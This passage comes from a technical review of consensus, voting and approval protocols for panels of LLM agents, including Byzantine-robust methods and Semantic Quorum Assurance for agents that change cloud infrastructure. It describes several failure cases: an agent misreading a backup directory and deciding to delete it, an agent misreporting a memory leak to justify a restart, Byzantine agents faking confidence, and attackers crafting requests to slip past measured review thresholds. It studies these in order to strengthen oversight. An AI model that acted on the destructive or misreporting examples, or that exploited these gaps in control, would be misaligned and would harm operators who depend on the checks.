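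This delay protects the result if the leader crashes. The other agents elect a new leader, which asks for their stored sets and waits for five replies. Any two groups of five out of nine overlap, so at least one reply contains the set used to produce the last output or a more recent one. The new leader continues from the most recent set it receives.

In the 17, 17, 13 example, both α and β are two. In the first round, two agents answer 17, so the leader starts a count for 17 at one. One agent then finds its error, and the second round gives 13, 17 and 13. The majority has changed, so the leader restarts the count at one for 13. In the third round, 13 still has a majority, so the count reaches two and the leader outputs 13. If two agents had answered 13 from the start, the leader could have finished after the second round.

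The same rule would have output 17 if both agents had repeated their mistake. Agents can keep the same answers for two rounds because they are right or because they share an error. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes the same limit for another stopping rule, a statistical test that adds up evidence after each round until it can declare consensus or no consensus. In simulated debates, agents sometimes agreed quickly on a wrong answer, and the test ended the debate there. When the test finds no consensus, the system shows a person the individual high-confidence votes.

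### Savings in time and tokens

Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a conventional debate system that waits for every agent in each round and takes a majority vote after a fixed limit. The times below are averages for three commercial models, and the token counts are averages per problem. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the IMO set contains olympiad problems.

| Benchmark | Time, fixed limit | Time, Aegean | Tokens, fixed limit | Tokens, Aegean |
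|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.2 s | 8.0 s | 5,700 | 1,300 |
| MMLU | 57.2 s | 13.8 s | 10,700 | 3,300 |
| AIME | 72.5 s | 26.4 s | 59,900 | 46,000 |
| IMO | 543.6 s | 198.8 s | 73,800 | 64,800 |

The largest speed-up was 20-fold, on AIME with models running on the researchers' own hardware. Aegean averaged about 325 seconds, compared with 6,571 for the conventional system with a six-round limit. Much of that gap came from queues, because new problems arrived every second while earlier ones waited for slow agents.

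Aegean avoids this by cancelling agents that are still working once their answers can no longer change the result. It lost little accuracy compared with the conventional system, scoring 97% against 98% on GSM8K, 60% against 60% on AIME, and 47% against 49.5% on the IMO problems. The best single models scored 93%, 46.7% and 18% on the same three sets. Cancelling is riskier for the access review. If one reviewer takes longest because it checks the policy most carefully, the group may decide before that reviewer can object.

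On GSM8K, accuracy was 85% when the leader accepted an answer after one round of agreement and about 98% when it required two. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. On the IMO problems with five models, accuracy was about 43% when three answers had to match. Requiring all five to match did not improve accuracy and raised the average time from 1,346 to 1,695 seconds.

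Ruan and colleagues did not compare Aegean with a plain vote on independent first answers, which often matched or beat debate in experiments by Choi and colleagues. The Aegean results are good evidence that a discussion can end sooner with little loss, but they don't show whether the agents needed the discussion.

### Whether agents adopt the best answer they read

Aegean's promises about quality depend on one assumption. If S is the set of answers that an agent reads, R(S) is its revised answer and Q measures quality, then

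Q(R(S)) ≥ Q(s) for every answer s in S

In words, an agent's revised answer is always at least as good as the best answer it has just read. Every answer in a new refinement set is then at least as good as every answer in the previous set, so quality never falls from round to round.

Ruan and colleagues tested this by pairing a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered alone, read the other's answer and reasoning, and then answered again. On 90 AIME problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 70% to 72%. Ruan and colleagues take these results as support for the assumption.

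The AIME figures contradict the idea that Llama always matched the best answer it read. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 63 of the problems (70%), but Llama solved only 49 after reading its work, so Llama got at least 14 problems wrong after reading a correct solution. The shortfall was smaller on GSM8K, where Llama scored 96% after reading a model that had scored 98%. The stronger model was more stable, but it changed ten of its AIME answers for a net gain of two, so at least four of those changes did not correct a mistake.

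When the assumption fails, a later refinement set can be worse than an earlier one, and the proofs no longer guarantee the quality of the output. The proof that Aegean eventually produces an answer covers only a leader that outputs as soon as the basic rule allows, but agents that keep disagreeing may never satisfy α and β. Ruan and colleagues therefore capped the discussion at five rounds in their experiments, which brings back a fixed limit as a last resort.

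Choi and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite, that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Llama's large gains are hard to reconcile with that as a general rule. The difference probably arises because Choi and colleagues used copies of one model, while Llama was reading the output of a much stronger one. A panel of similar reviewers would probably gain less from Aegean's exchanges than the test suggests.

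### From crashes to lies

Aegean handles only crash faults. Up to four of nine agents may stop responding, but the others must follow the protocol. A single Byzantine leader could suppress any answer or announce a majority that did not exist.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats wrong answers as crashes, on the grounds that they are mistaken but not malicious. Its design therefore uses 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 to tolerate f faulty ones. This is enough if one trusted program counts the votes, because f + 1 right answers outvote f wrong ones. However, a mistaken agent, unlike a crashed one, votes for a wrong answer, so if one misreading affects more than f agents, the wrong answer wins.

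### Weighted voting under a leader

In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept a leader but required other models to endorse its answer. The model that receives a user's request becomes the leader and sends its answer to the rest. Each follower writes its own answer, compares the two, and votes for the leader's unless it judges its own to be better.

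Each model's vote has a weight that combines its share of the total score for answer quality with its share of the total score for trustworthiness, and the weights add up to 1. If supporters of the answer, including the leader, hold more than two thirds of the weight, the leader combines their signatures into a certificate and sends it to the followers, which check and confirm it. Once the confirmations also carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader records the answer on a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed. The leader then adjusts the weights for the next request.

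With nine equally weighted models, an answer needs seven supporters. If one model holds 40% of the weight, the other eight cannot approve anything without it. The safety proof of Luo and colleagues allows f faulty models out of 3f + 1, but the protocol counts votes by weight. Two highly trusted models out of nine could hold more than a third of the total weight, and if both were compromised, the group could be unsafe even though the number of faulty models was within the proof's limit. Each leader also calculates the weights for its own round, so a dishonest leader might favour its allies unless the followers checked the weights as well as the signatures.

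The evidence for the design comes mostly from simulation. Luo and colleagues took the quality scores from fifteen volunteers, who rated ten models on tasks such as recall, reasoning and coding, but drew the trust scores from assumed probability distributions. In simulated wireless networks, their protocol took 27% to 83% less time than three alternatives. They measure security as the probability that the leader's answer gets enough votes, which would be just as high for a group that readily approved bad answers.

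In a separate test with real models, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi wrote instructions for avoiding a collision in 20 traffic accidents described in text, then voted on each other's instructions. Volunteers gave the chosen instructions an average of 92.25 out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for each model alone. All four models started with equal trust and no vehicle carried out the instructions, so the test provides little evidence of how the weighting would work with a malicious model.

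### Scoring every answer without a leader

A vote on one leader's proposal can approve an answer when better ones are available. Suppose nine agents could be ranked by the quality of their answers, and each votes for the leader's answer if it is better than the agent's own. A leader ranked fifth gets its own vote and those of the four agents below it, which is a majority. With a quorum of six, the answer of a leader ranked fourth would still pass. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, add that a Byzantine leader can waste a round, and a series of them can waste several. Wasted rounds are expensive when each one requires new calls to language models.

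The DecentLLMs system has no leader. Worker agents answer the question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or uses faulty logic. The evaluators then exchange scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents a Byzantine member from giving different scores to different peers. Every honest evaluator therefore has the same scores and can work out the same winner.

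DecentLLMs treats each evaluator's five scores for an answer as a point in five dimensions and combines the points with a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer totals of 66 to 100 out of 100, and a Byzantine evaluator gave it 0. The average total was 78.9, but the geometric median gave a total of 88.2, close to the totals most of the honest evaluators gave.

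DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A leader-based vote got 64 right with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. However, Jo and Park simulated both leader-based votes by assuming that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass. Real leaders would often propose better answers, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. Jo and Park also did not report results for a plain vote among the workers.

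The speed comparison also used a worst case. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were Byzantine, while the simulated leader-based systems took longer with each additional Byzantine leader. The drawback is that DecentLLMs assumes a synchronous network, so its designers have to choose a time limit long enough for the slowest honest model. Synchrony and signatures are meant to let the system tolerate almost half of its evaluators being Byzantine, rather than fewer than a third.

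To test this limit, Jo and Park added Byzantine evaluators one at a time to a group of eight honest ones. The system selected a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it selected the Byzantine worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority. A geometric median stops a minority from moving a score arbitrarily far, but the minority can still move it within the range of the honest scores, which was wide in this test. The evaluators also ranked one wrong answer above two right ones, and no method of combining scores can correct a misjudgment that most evaluators share.

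### Confidence as voting weight

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, present CP-WBFT, a method that relies on each agent's confidence in its own answer. There are two ways to measure this confidence. The simpler one is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1. The other uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing the answer. The method averages these activations over the answer, compresses them from about 4,096 values to 256, and passes them to a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer is correct. On maths test data, this classifier was right about 85% of the time.

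Agents exchange answers and confidence scores with their neighbours in a network. An agent with a more confident neighbour adopts that neighbour's answer. The group then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so one confident agent can outweigh six doubtful ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested seven agents and labelled six of them (85.7%) Byzantine. With the classifier, the group answered every question correctly in all seven network layouts they tried, both in maths and in judging whether requests were safe to answer. Using the agents' stated confidence instead was less reliable. When every agent could communicate with every other, the group was right on 90% of the maths questions but only 30% of the safety questions.

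### Why this leaves the one-third bound standing

Under the classical bound, a group of seven can withstand at most two Byzantine members. Once a third or more of the members are Byzantine, some pattern of lies can defeat any protocol. Zheng and colleagues describe their results as exceeding this bound, but they tested a much easier case. A group can survive any number of milder faults without contradicting the bound.

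The six faulty agents were weaker language models answering as well as they could. In the test with stated confidence, the honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the others ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the six lied about its confidence, colluded, or sent different answers to different neighbours. In maths, 70% of all answers in the fully connected network were right before any communication, so the "Byzantine" agents must have been right about 65% of the time even if GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes.

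In the tests with the classifier, the honest agent ran Llama 3.1 and the other six ran Llama 3. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, picked to create a clear gap between the two models. Exactly one in seven of the initial answers was right, as would happen if Llama 3.1 solved every question and Llama 3 solved none. The method then had to pick out one model's right answers from another model's wrong ones, using a classifier trained for that purpose.

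An agent could also check the answers by working through the reasoning in each maths solution. In the classical problem, a participant holds a private value, and the others cannot tell from its messages whether it is telling the truth. An agent that can find the error in each of six wrong solutions does not need to trust the other agents, so the number of liars matters much less.

Finally, the experiment measured accuracy, not agreement. Agreement in the classical sense is trivial when there is only one correct participant. In a chain, where each agent communicates only with its immediate neighbours, the classifier method chose the right group answer every time, but only 43% of the agents ended up holding it. The perfect score came from a final step that compared all seven agents' answers and confidence scores, whereas classical protocols have to work without a trusted central counter.

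### Faulty agents that claim certainty

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, objected to CP-WBFT because a Byzantine agent can lie about its confidence. Any agent that always reports 1.0 will win over less confident neighbours. Reading confidence from internal activations doesn't solve the problem if whoever controls the agent can alter the score before sending it.

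Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores the sender's confidence. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours. The recipient solves the problem itself and scores both its own answer and the incoming ones from 0 to 1. It then applies a version of the trimming filter. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it will tolerate. For example, an agent with F = 3 that scores its own answer at 0.8 and its neighbours' at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 discards the last three. The agent rereads its own answer and the ones it kept, revises its answer if it sees reason to, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

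If a reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, by the same counting argument as for numbers. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so the result protects it only as far as it can tell good answers from bad.

Filtering could also split the network into groups that ignore each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require a network to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Some information then still crosses between the groups after each agent discards F messages. A fully connected network of seven agents meets the condition for F = 3, and one of nine agents meets it for F = 4. Sparser networks can also meet it, which reduces the amount of text that agents have to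 read.

Three unreliable agents out of seven is again more than a third, but the proofs guarantee less than classical agreement does. They show that good information survives the filter and can spread, but not that the honest agents will adopt it or reach the same answer.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups that included Byzantine agents, which sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. One of the seven agents was Byzantine in the first three tests below, and three were in the last. The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after communication in a fully connected network.

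| Test | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

CP-WBFT clearly cannot withstand false confidence. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage, but its strong agents still became slightly less accurate in all four tests. On HMMT, the most informative test, all four honest agents solved every problem on their own, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three. But after six rounds of communication, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems.

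The method helped weaker models more. On MATH-500, a larger set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 42% to 55% in a fully connected network, while the stronger Qwen3-4B's rose from 68% to 72%. These gains require many model calls, because each agent needs one for its first answer and two more per round. Nine reviewers would need 117 calls for six rounds, compared with nine for a vote.

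The attack was also fairly easy to detect, because an answer to a different question looks wrong to anyone who has worked through the right one. A Byzantine reviewer of the access request would more likely offer a plausible but false reading of the policy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. If most of the nine reviewers misread the policy in the same way, they would score one another's mistaken approvals highly and filter out the reviewer that had noticed the problem.

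## The case for checking plans against outside evidence

Weighted votes and agreement protocols both start from the reviewers' verdicts. If seven of the nine reviewers misread the access policy in the same way, neither method adds any information about the policy. He and Yu argue that the missing information has to come from outside the verdicts, and they give two short proofs to support this.

### A correct procedure with a harmful result

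The first proof is a single example. Suppose none of the nine reviewers is Byzantine and the quorum is seven. All nine receive the same request, snapshot and policy, and each vote includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that ties it to those exact documents. The requested change would break the isolation boundary, but seven reviewers misjudge it and sign an approval, while the other two abstain. Every signature is genuine, every message arrives on time, and no reviewer signs contradictory verdicts. The seven signatures form a valid certificate, so a consensus protocol that accepts such certificates will accept this one. The protocol satisfies agreement and termination, but every machine applies the same harmful change.

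A designer might try to prevent this with a stricter rule, such as unanimity, extra weight for trusted reviewers or a minimum stated confidence. The second proof covers every rule that uses only the reviewers' identities, signatures and stated verdicts. Any rule that can approve a change must accept some set of votes. He and Yu take one such set and imagine two worlds that could produce it. In one, the new permission stops at the isolation boundary. In the other, the account also inherits a role that the snapshot leaves out, and the permission crosses the boundary. The request, hashes, signatures and verdicts are identical in both worlds, so the rule approves the harmful change in the second world too.

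The setup doesn't limit how often reviewers make this mistake, so He and Yu can assume reviewers that always approve in the second world. The rule then certifies a bad plan with probability 1.

This is a worst-case result, so votes can still carry information. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent and better than chance, which is the kind of limit on errors that the second proof leaves out. Supporters of voting can accept the proof and still rely on votes, but they have to justify that assumption with something other than the votes. The method for estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement needs the same kind of justification, because it has to assume that most reviewers are better than chance.

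### Four kinds of grounding

He and Yu use "grounding" for whatever connects an approval to the facts, and allow four kinds. The first is a program that gives the correct verdict on every request. The second is a trusted verifier outside the group, such as an engineer who tries the change on a copy of the production system. The third is a limit on how many reviewers will wrongly approve the same bad request, estimated from past cases with known answers. The fourth is independent evidence that rules out the harmful interpretation, such as a complete export of the account's live permissions, including inherited ones.

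A guarantee needs at least one of these, but no particular one. The thresholds that Li and Hai fitted to 1,557 labelled items are an example of the third kind. The labels are outside evidence, so better counting and outside evidence can be used together.

Even a correct verdict protects the system only if it answers the right question. He and Yu distinguish a plan's semantic validity from its execution safety, which is whether carrying it out does no harm. A plan can meet every written requirement and still cause damage that none of them rules out.

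### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) presents an approval system for AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure. In one example, an agent that has to free disk space finds a directory called "/backups/active/", takes "active" to mean backups still being written, and decides to delete the contents. But the directory holds the database's only current restore points. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is well formed, so ordinary access controls allow the deletion.

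Under Semantic Quorum Assurance, the agent must submit an execution contract instead of running the command itself. The contract lists the resources the agent wants to change, the operations it wants to perform, and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. The agent attaches an evidence chain, which contains the system readings, tool outputs and reasoning behind the proposal.

The control plane, the trusted software that manages the infrastructure, then scores the possible consequences from 0 to 1:

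base = max(blast radius × privilege, γ × irreversibility, λ × data sensitivity)

risk = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × uncertainty)

Blast radius is the share of the infrastructure that the change affects. Uncertainty rises when the evidence is short, old or incomplete. The company sets γ, λ and η between 0 and 1. Suppose all three are 1, and the write-access request scores 0.5 for blast radius, 0.8 for privilege, 0.6 for irreversibility and 0.5 for data sensitivity. The base is 0.6, the largest of 0.4 (blast radius times privilege), 0.6 and 0.5. Because the base is the maximum, a low score on one danger cannot offset a high score on another. An uncertainty of 0.5 then raises the risk to 0.8.

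Riskier changes get larger panels, with two, four or seven reviewers in the prototype. The control plane picks reviewers by their record in the relevant field and requires a mix of models and roles, such as security auditor, database administrator and backup reviewer. It leaves out any reviewer whose past errors overlap too much with those of a reviewer already on the panel, and it allows less overlap for riskier changes.

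Each reviewer works in a sealed environment and cannot change anything. It reads the contract, the evidence chain and a snapshot of the system that the control plane fetched separately. The snapshot matters because the proposing agent compiled the evidence chain. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads a memory cache and reports a memory leak to justify restarting a service. A hash of that report would prove only that all the reviewers had read the same false statement, while a separate snapshot gives them a chance to notice the error.

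The reviewers sign their verdicts, and the control plane adds up the approvals, weighting each by the reviewer's authority and by a confidence score adjusted for the reviewer's past accuracy. The total must pass a threshold that rises with the risk of the change. A confident rejection from a critical role, such as the backup reviewer, blocks the change regardless of the total.

The last step is an execution gate, the only component that can modify the infrastructure. It repeats the panel selection to confirm that nobody substituted more lenient reviewers, checks the signatures and hashes, and rejects the change if the control plane's record of the system has changed since the vote. He and Yu prove that no change can bypass this gate as long as the gate and its keys remain secure, but they don't claim to prove that the changes it allows are safe. The reviewers still have to interpret the snapshot,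 so the system depends mainly on measured error rates, the third kind of grounding.

### The prototype test

The prototype reduced approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5% to 0.3%, but the 18.5% is the rate for an agent that reviews its own proposal, which is a weak baseline. The full comparison follows.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in a policy engine | 34.7% | 2.1% |
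| Proposing agent reviews its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

He and Yu built the test themselves, generating 500 scenarios from templates covering databases, access control and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Of the 150 unsafe scenarios, 96 followed patterns from public incidents, but none came from a live system. Programs labelled each scenario by testing whether the change would break a stated condition, and He and Yu checked the labels. They used 100 scenarios to tune the reviewers' weights and thresholds. The results come from 370 others, each run five times. The 0.3% represents about two wrong approvals in 600 runs.

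He and Yu excluded 40 ambiguous scenarios from the safety results, 30 of them from the test set. In one, an agent wants to replace a database password, but the evidence doesn't show whether the programs that use the password are ready for the new one. A careful reviewer should reject the change or ask for more information. The excluded cases may matter most, because missing evidence is a central problem for this approach.

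The tuning and test scenarios also came from the same families of templates. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu later called random splits within one family of tasks insufficient and recommended holding back whole families for testing. By that standard, the 0.3% result is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of change. The policy engine's 34.7% is also hard to explain. Fixed rules give the same answer on every run, so with 120 unsafe test scenarios the closest possible rates are 34.2% and 35.0%.

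The comparison with the one-model panel overstates the value of model diversity, because that panel used only the compact model, while the full system also had two leading general-purpose models. Unsafe approvals rose to 6.9% when He and Yu removed only the diversity requirement, to 3.7% when they removed vetoes, and to 14.8% when they replaced specialist roles with generic instructions. In a simulation where the reviewers' errors coincided completely, unsafe approvals were 8.4%.

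The prototype is good evidence that a varied panel of specialists beats self-review on problems of this type, but it does not show how much of the gain came from outside evidence. No test removed the separate snapshot or the evidence chain, or compared the prototype with a plain majority vote of the same panel.

The panels were fast enough for most configuration changes, taking a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk requests and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. A seven-member panel used about 82,700 tokens per request, ten times as many as a two-member panel.

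### Examining the point of disagreement

Reviewers usually give reasons with their verdicts, but a vote counts only the verdicts. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that also uses the reasons. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings. This produces a tree in which agents share a path while they agree and branch off where they differ.

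At each fork, another language model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks each branch's facts and arithmetic, logic, adherence to the problem's constraints, and any added assumptions, then follows the better-supported branch to the next fork. In one word problem about pizza, most agents gave the same wrong answer. The auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities from different pizza sizes, and another for counting a guest named Kate who wasn't in the problem.

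Yang and colleagues added AgentAuditor to four existing multi-agent systems and tested it on three maths benchmarks and MMLU. On average, it was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but some agent had the right answer, AgentAuditor found that answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. A language model that judged the complete solutions did so in 7% and 73% of cases. AgentAuditor also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. It used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for the judge, because it read only the parts where agents differed.

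The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit was smaller for stronger models. With the strongest, Qwen-7B, AgentAuditor gained 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples with known answers to stop it from favouring popular branches. To do the same, the company would need labelled access reviews.

AgentAuditor relies only partly on outside evidence. A fork is often a disagreement about something anyone can check, such as a sum or whether Kate appears in the problem. But the auditor is a language model and may misjudge the fork. If all nine reviewers make the same mistake at the same step, the tree has no fork there, so the auditor never examines that step.

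### Which decisions to check

Independent checks take time and money, so a company may want to check only some decisions, and close votes seem the natural choice. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when checking close votes works, using a mathematical model of nine reviewers instead of live agents. Each reviewer normally errs 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, bad shared evidence raises every reviewer's error rate to either 80% or 90%. The check replaces the group's verdict with that of a verifier that errs 2% of the time.

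The model gives the following probabilities that the majority is wrong.

| Vote | Error rate of 80% with bad evidence | Error rate of 90% with bad evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the first column, close votes are the best to check. Checking every 5–4 and 6–3 decision covers 26% of cases and reduces the overall error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random reduces it to 9.06%.

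In the second column, a unanimous vote is the least reliable result. Nine reviewers with good evidence all choose the right answer only 13% of the time, but nine with very misleading evidence all choose the wrong one 39% of the time. Such evidence is rare, but it accounts for about a quarter of unanimous votes. Checking close votes now gives an error rate of 9.98%, worse than the 9.41% from random checks. Checking votes in order of how much a check helps, starting with the unanimous ones, gives 6.73%.

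The two columns differ by only ten points in one error rate, which the company cannot determine from the votes. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend checking a sample of past decisions at every vote margin to find out where majorities go wrong. This requires trusted labels, and a company with few reviewed requests may find too few unanimous mistakes to estimate how often they occur.

The verifier also has to be independent of the evidence that misled the group. If it errs every time the shared evidence is bad, checking every decision in the 80% case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than the 11.57% with no checks. A tenth reviewer reading the same out-of-date snapshot is therefore a poor verifier, no matter how capable its model is.

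### Why keep a committee if a checker exists

In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, if a company could verify every decision with the 2% verifier, its error rate would be 2%, lower than under any selective policy. The nine votes would have no effect on the outcome. Someone could fairly object that outside evidence makes the committee pointless.

For some requests this is right. He and Yu accept that no reviewer needs to vote where external validity applies, because every machine can run the same exact test. The machines may still need a protocol to agree on which valid request to carry out first, but that doesn't require judging the requests.

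A committee is useful when the checker is resource-intensive or incomplete. A resource-intensive checker, such as a full rehearsal on a copy of the production system, can be reserved for the cases where votes are least reliable. An incomplete checker is harder to deal with. In the prototype test, the fixed rules rejected few safe changes but missed about a third of the unsafe ones, because they checked only the structure of a request and not its circumstances. For this reason, He and Yu keep such rules as a first filter and send what passes to the committee.

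In He and Yu's test scenarios, programs could determine which changes were unsafe because He and Yu wrote each template around a hazard they already knew how to test for. An operator facing a new proposal doesn't know which hazard to test for.

A test can also miss the danger it appears to cover. In a sample contract from He and Yu, an agent asks to delete backup files more than 30 days old, subject to the condition "active-restores-exist". The condition requires at least one storage volume reserved for backups. Deleting every file on a volume leaves the volume in place, so the condition would hold even if no backup survived. The proposing agent also writes these conditions. A reviewer with the role of a backup specialist might notice the gap, but a program running the test as written could not.

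### Plans that no checker covers

Some plans have no reliable test, and past cases offer little guidance on how often reviewers misjudge them. In He and Yu's design, the system refuses to decide on such plans. Before the vote, it checks that the request belongs to a type of task on which the panel's error rates are known, that those measurements are recent, and that no reviewer's model has changed since. They suggest 30 days as a typical expiry period for the measurements. If any check fails, the request goes to a person. If the checks pass but too few reviewers approve, the system takes no action, but it does not treat the lack of approval as proof that the plan is bad.

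He and Yu also suggest a fallback for expired measurements: require approval from as many reviewers as possible while still allowing for Byzantine ones that stay silent. With nine reviewers and two faults, that means seven approvals. This fits poorly with their own proof, because seven approvals guarantee no more about the plan than five do if nobody knows how often the reviewers err together. Of the two fallbacks, only sending the request to a person adds new information.

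People are slow, however, and make mistakes too. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu assume rather than measure a median wait of 12 minutes for an on-call engineer. They also warn that someone who sees dozens of harmless requests an hour will start to approve them carelessly. Human review can therefore cover only a small share of requests. The engineer also needs evidence that the panel lacked, because an engineer who reads the same snapshot and the panel's approvals may repeat the panel's mistake.

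Another option is to change the plan so that a test can cover more of it. The operator who asked for write access to the production system could instead ask to edit one table for an hour, after saving a copy of it. A program can confirm the table, the time limit and the copy. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the edit makes sense, but a wrong approval would risk one recoverable table instead of all the live data.

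None of this helps if the system classifies an unusual request as routine. He and Yu warn that error rates measured on well-formed policy changes may not hold for partial migrations, ambiguous rollbacks or evidence an attacker has worded to mislead. An attacker who knows which cases the company measured can look for a harmful request that resembles them, which the panel will then review under a threshold set for easier cases.

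## Whether model errors are independent enough for voting

Because running outside checks on every request is impractical, many approvals will depend on votes alone. Those votes are less reliable when reviewers tend to err on the same requests. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models' errors overlap heavily, even among models from competing companies. In several of these studies, the best single model was at least as accurate as the whole panel.

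### The effective number of votes

Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every reviewer is right with probability p, one score has variance p(1 − p). The share of right votes among k reviewers is the average of k such scores. If two reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, then dividing by k², gives

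Var(share of right votes) = (p(1 − p) / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine reviewers count as nine independent votes if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, as five if ρ is 0.1, and as one if ρ is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ. Aksu (2026) points out in *Odds Law*, a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, that a thousand reviewers are worth about ten independent ones when ρ is 0.1.

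### A shared cause that extra reviewers cannot outvote

Suppose each of the nine reviewers errs on 30% of access requests. On one request in ten, a common cause such as an out-of-date snapshot makes each of them err with probability 0.9. Each must then err on 23.3% of the other requests, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.233 = 0.30. Apart from the common cause, their errors are independent. A majority is wrong on 99.9% of the requests with the bad snapshot and 3.7% of the rest:

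P(majority wrong) = 0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.037 ≈ 0.133

| Reviewers | Wrong majorities, independent errors | Wrong majorities, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.0% |

Going from nine reviewers to 25 removes almost all the errors on ordinary requests. On requests with the bad snapshot, a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely, so the overall error rate never falls below about 10%. Aksu proves more generally that, as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push each member's accuracy below one half. If that never happens, majority voting still converges on the right answer, but more slowly than with independent errors.

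The effective number of votes doesn't show which of these situations a panel is in. The errors in the example have a correlation of 0.19, so the nine reviewers have 3.6 effective votes. Another panel could have the same 30% error rate and correlation because its members find 64% of requests hard, judging those correctly only 55% of the time, and get 96.7% of the others right. Nine such reviewers return a wrong majority 24% of the time, far more often than the panel with the bad snapshot. But their majority's error rate has no floor. About a hundred of them would bring it down to 10%, and a larger panel would reduce it further.

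### Nine judges with two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models overlap. The models came from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators chose. The models each got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong.

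The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives the nine judges 2.18 effective votes. By the same formula, no panel with that correlation could exceed 2.6 effective votes, however large. Groups of five of the nine judges averaged 1.96.

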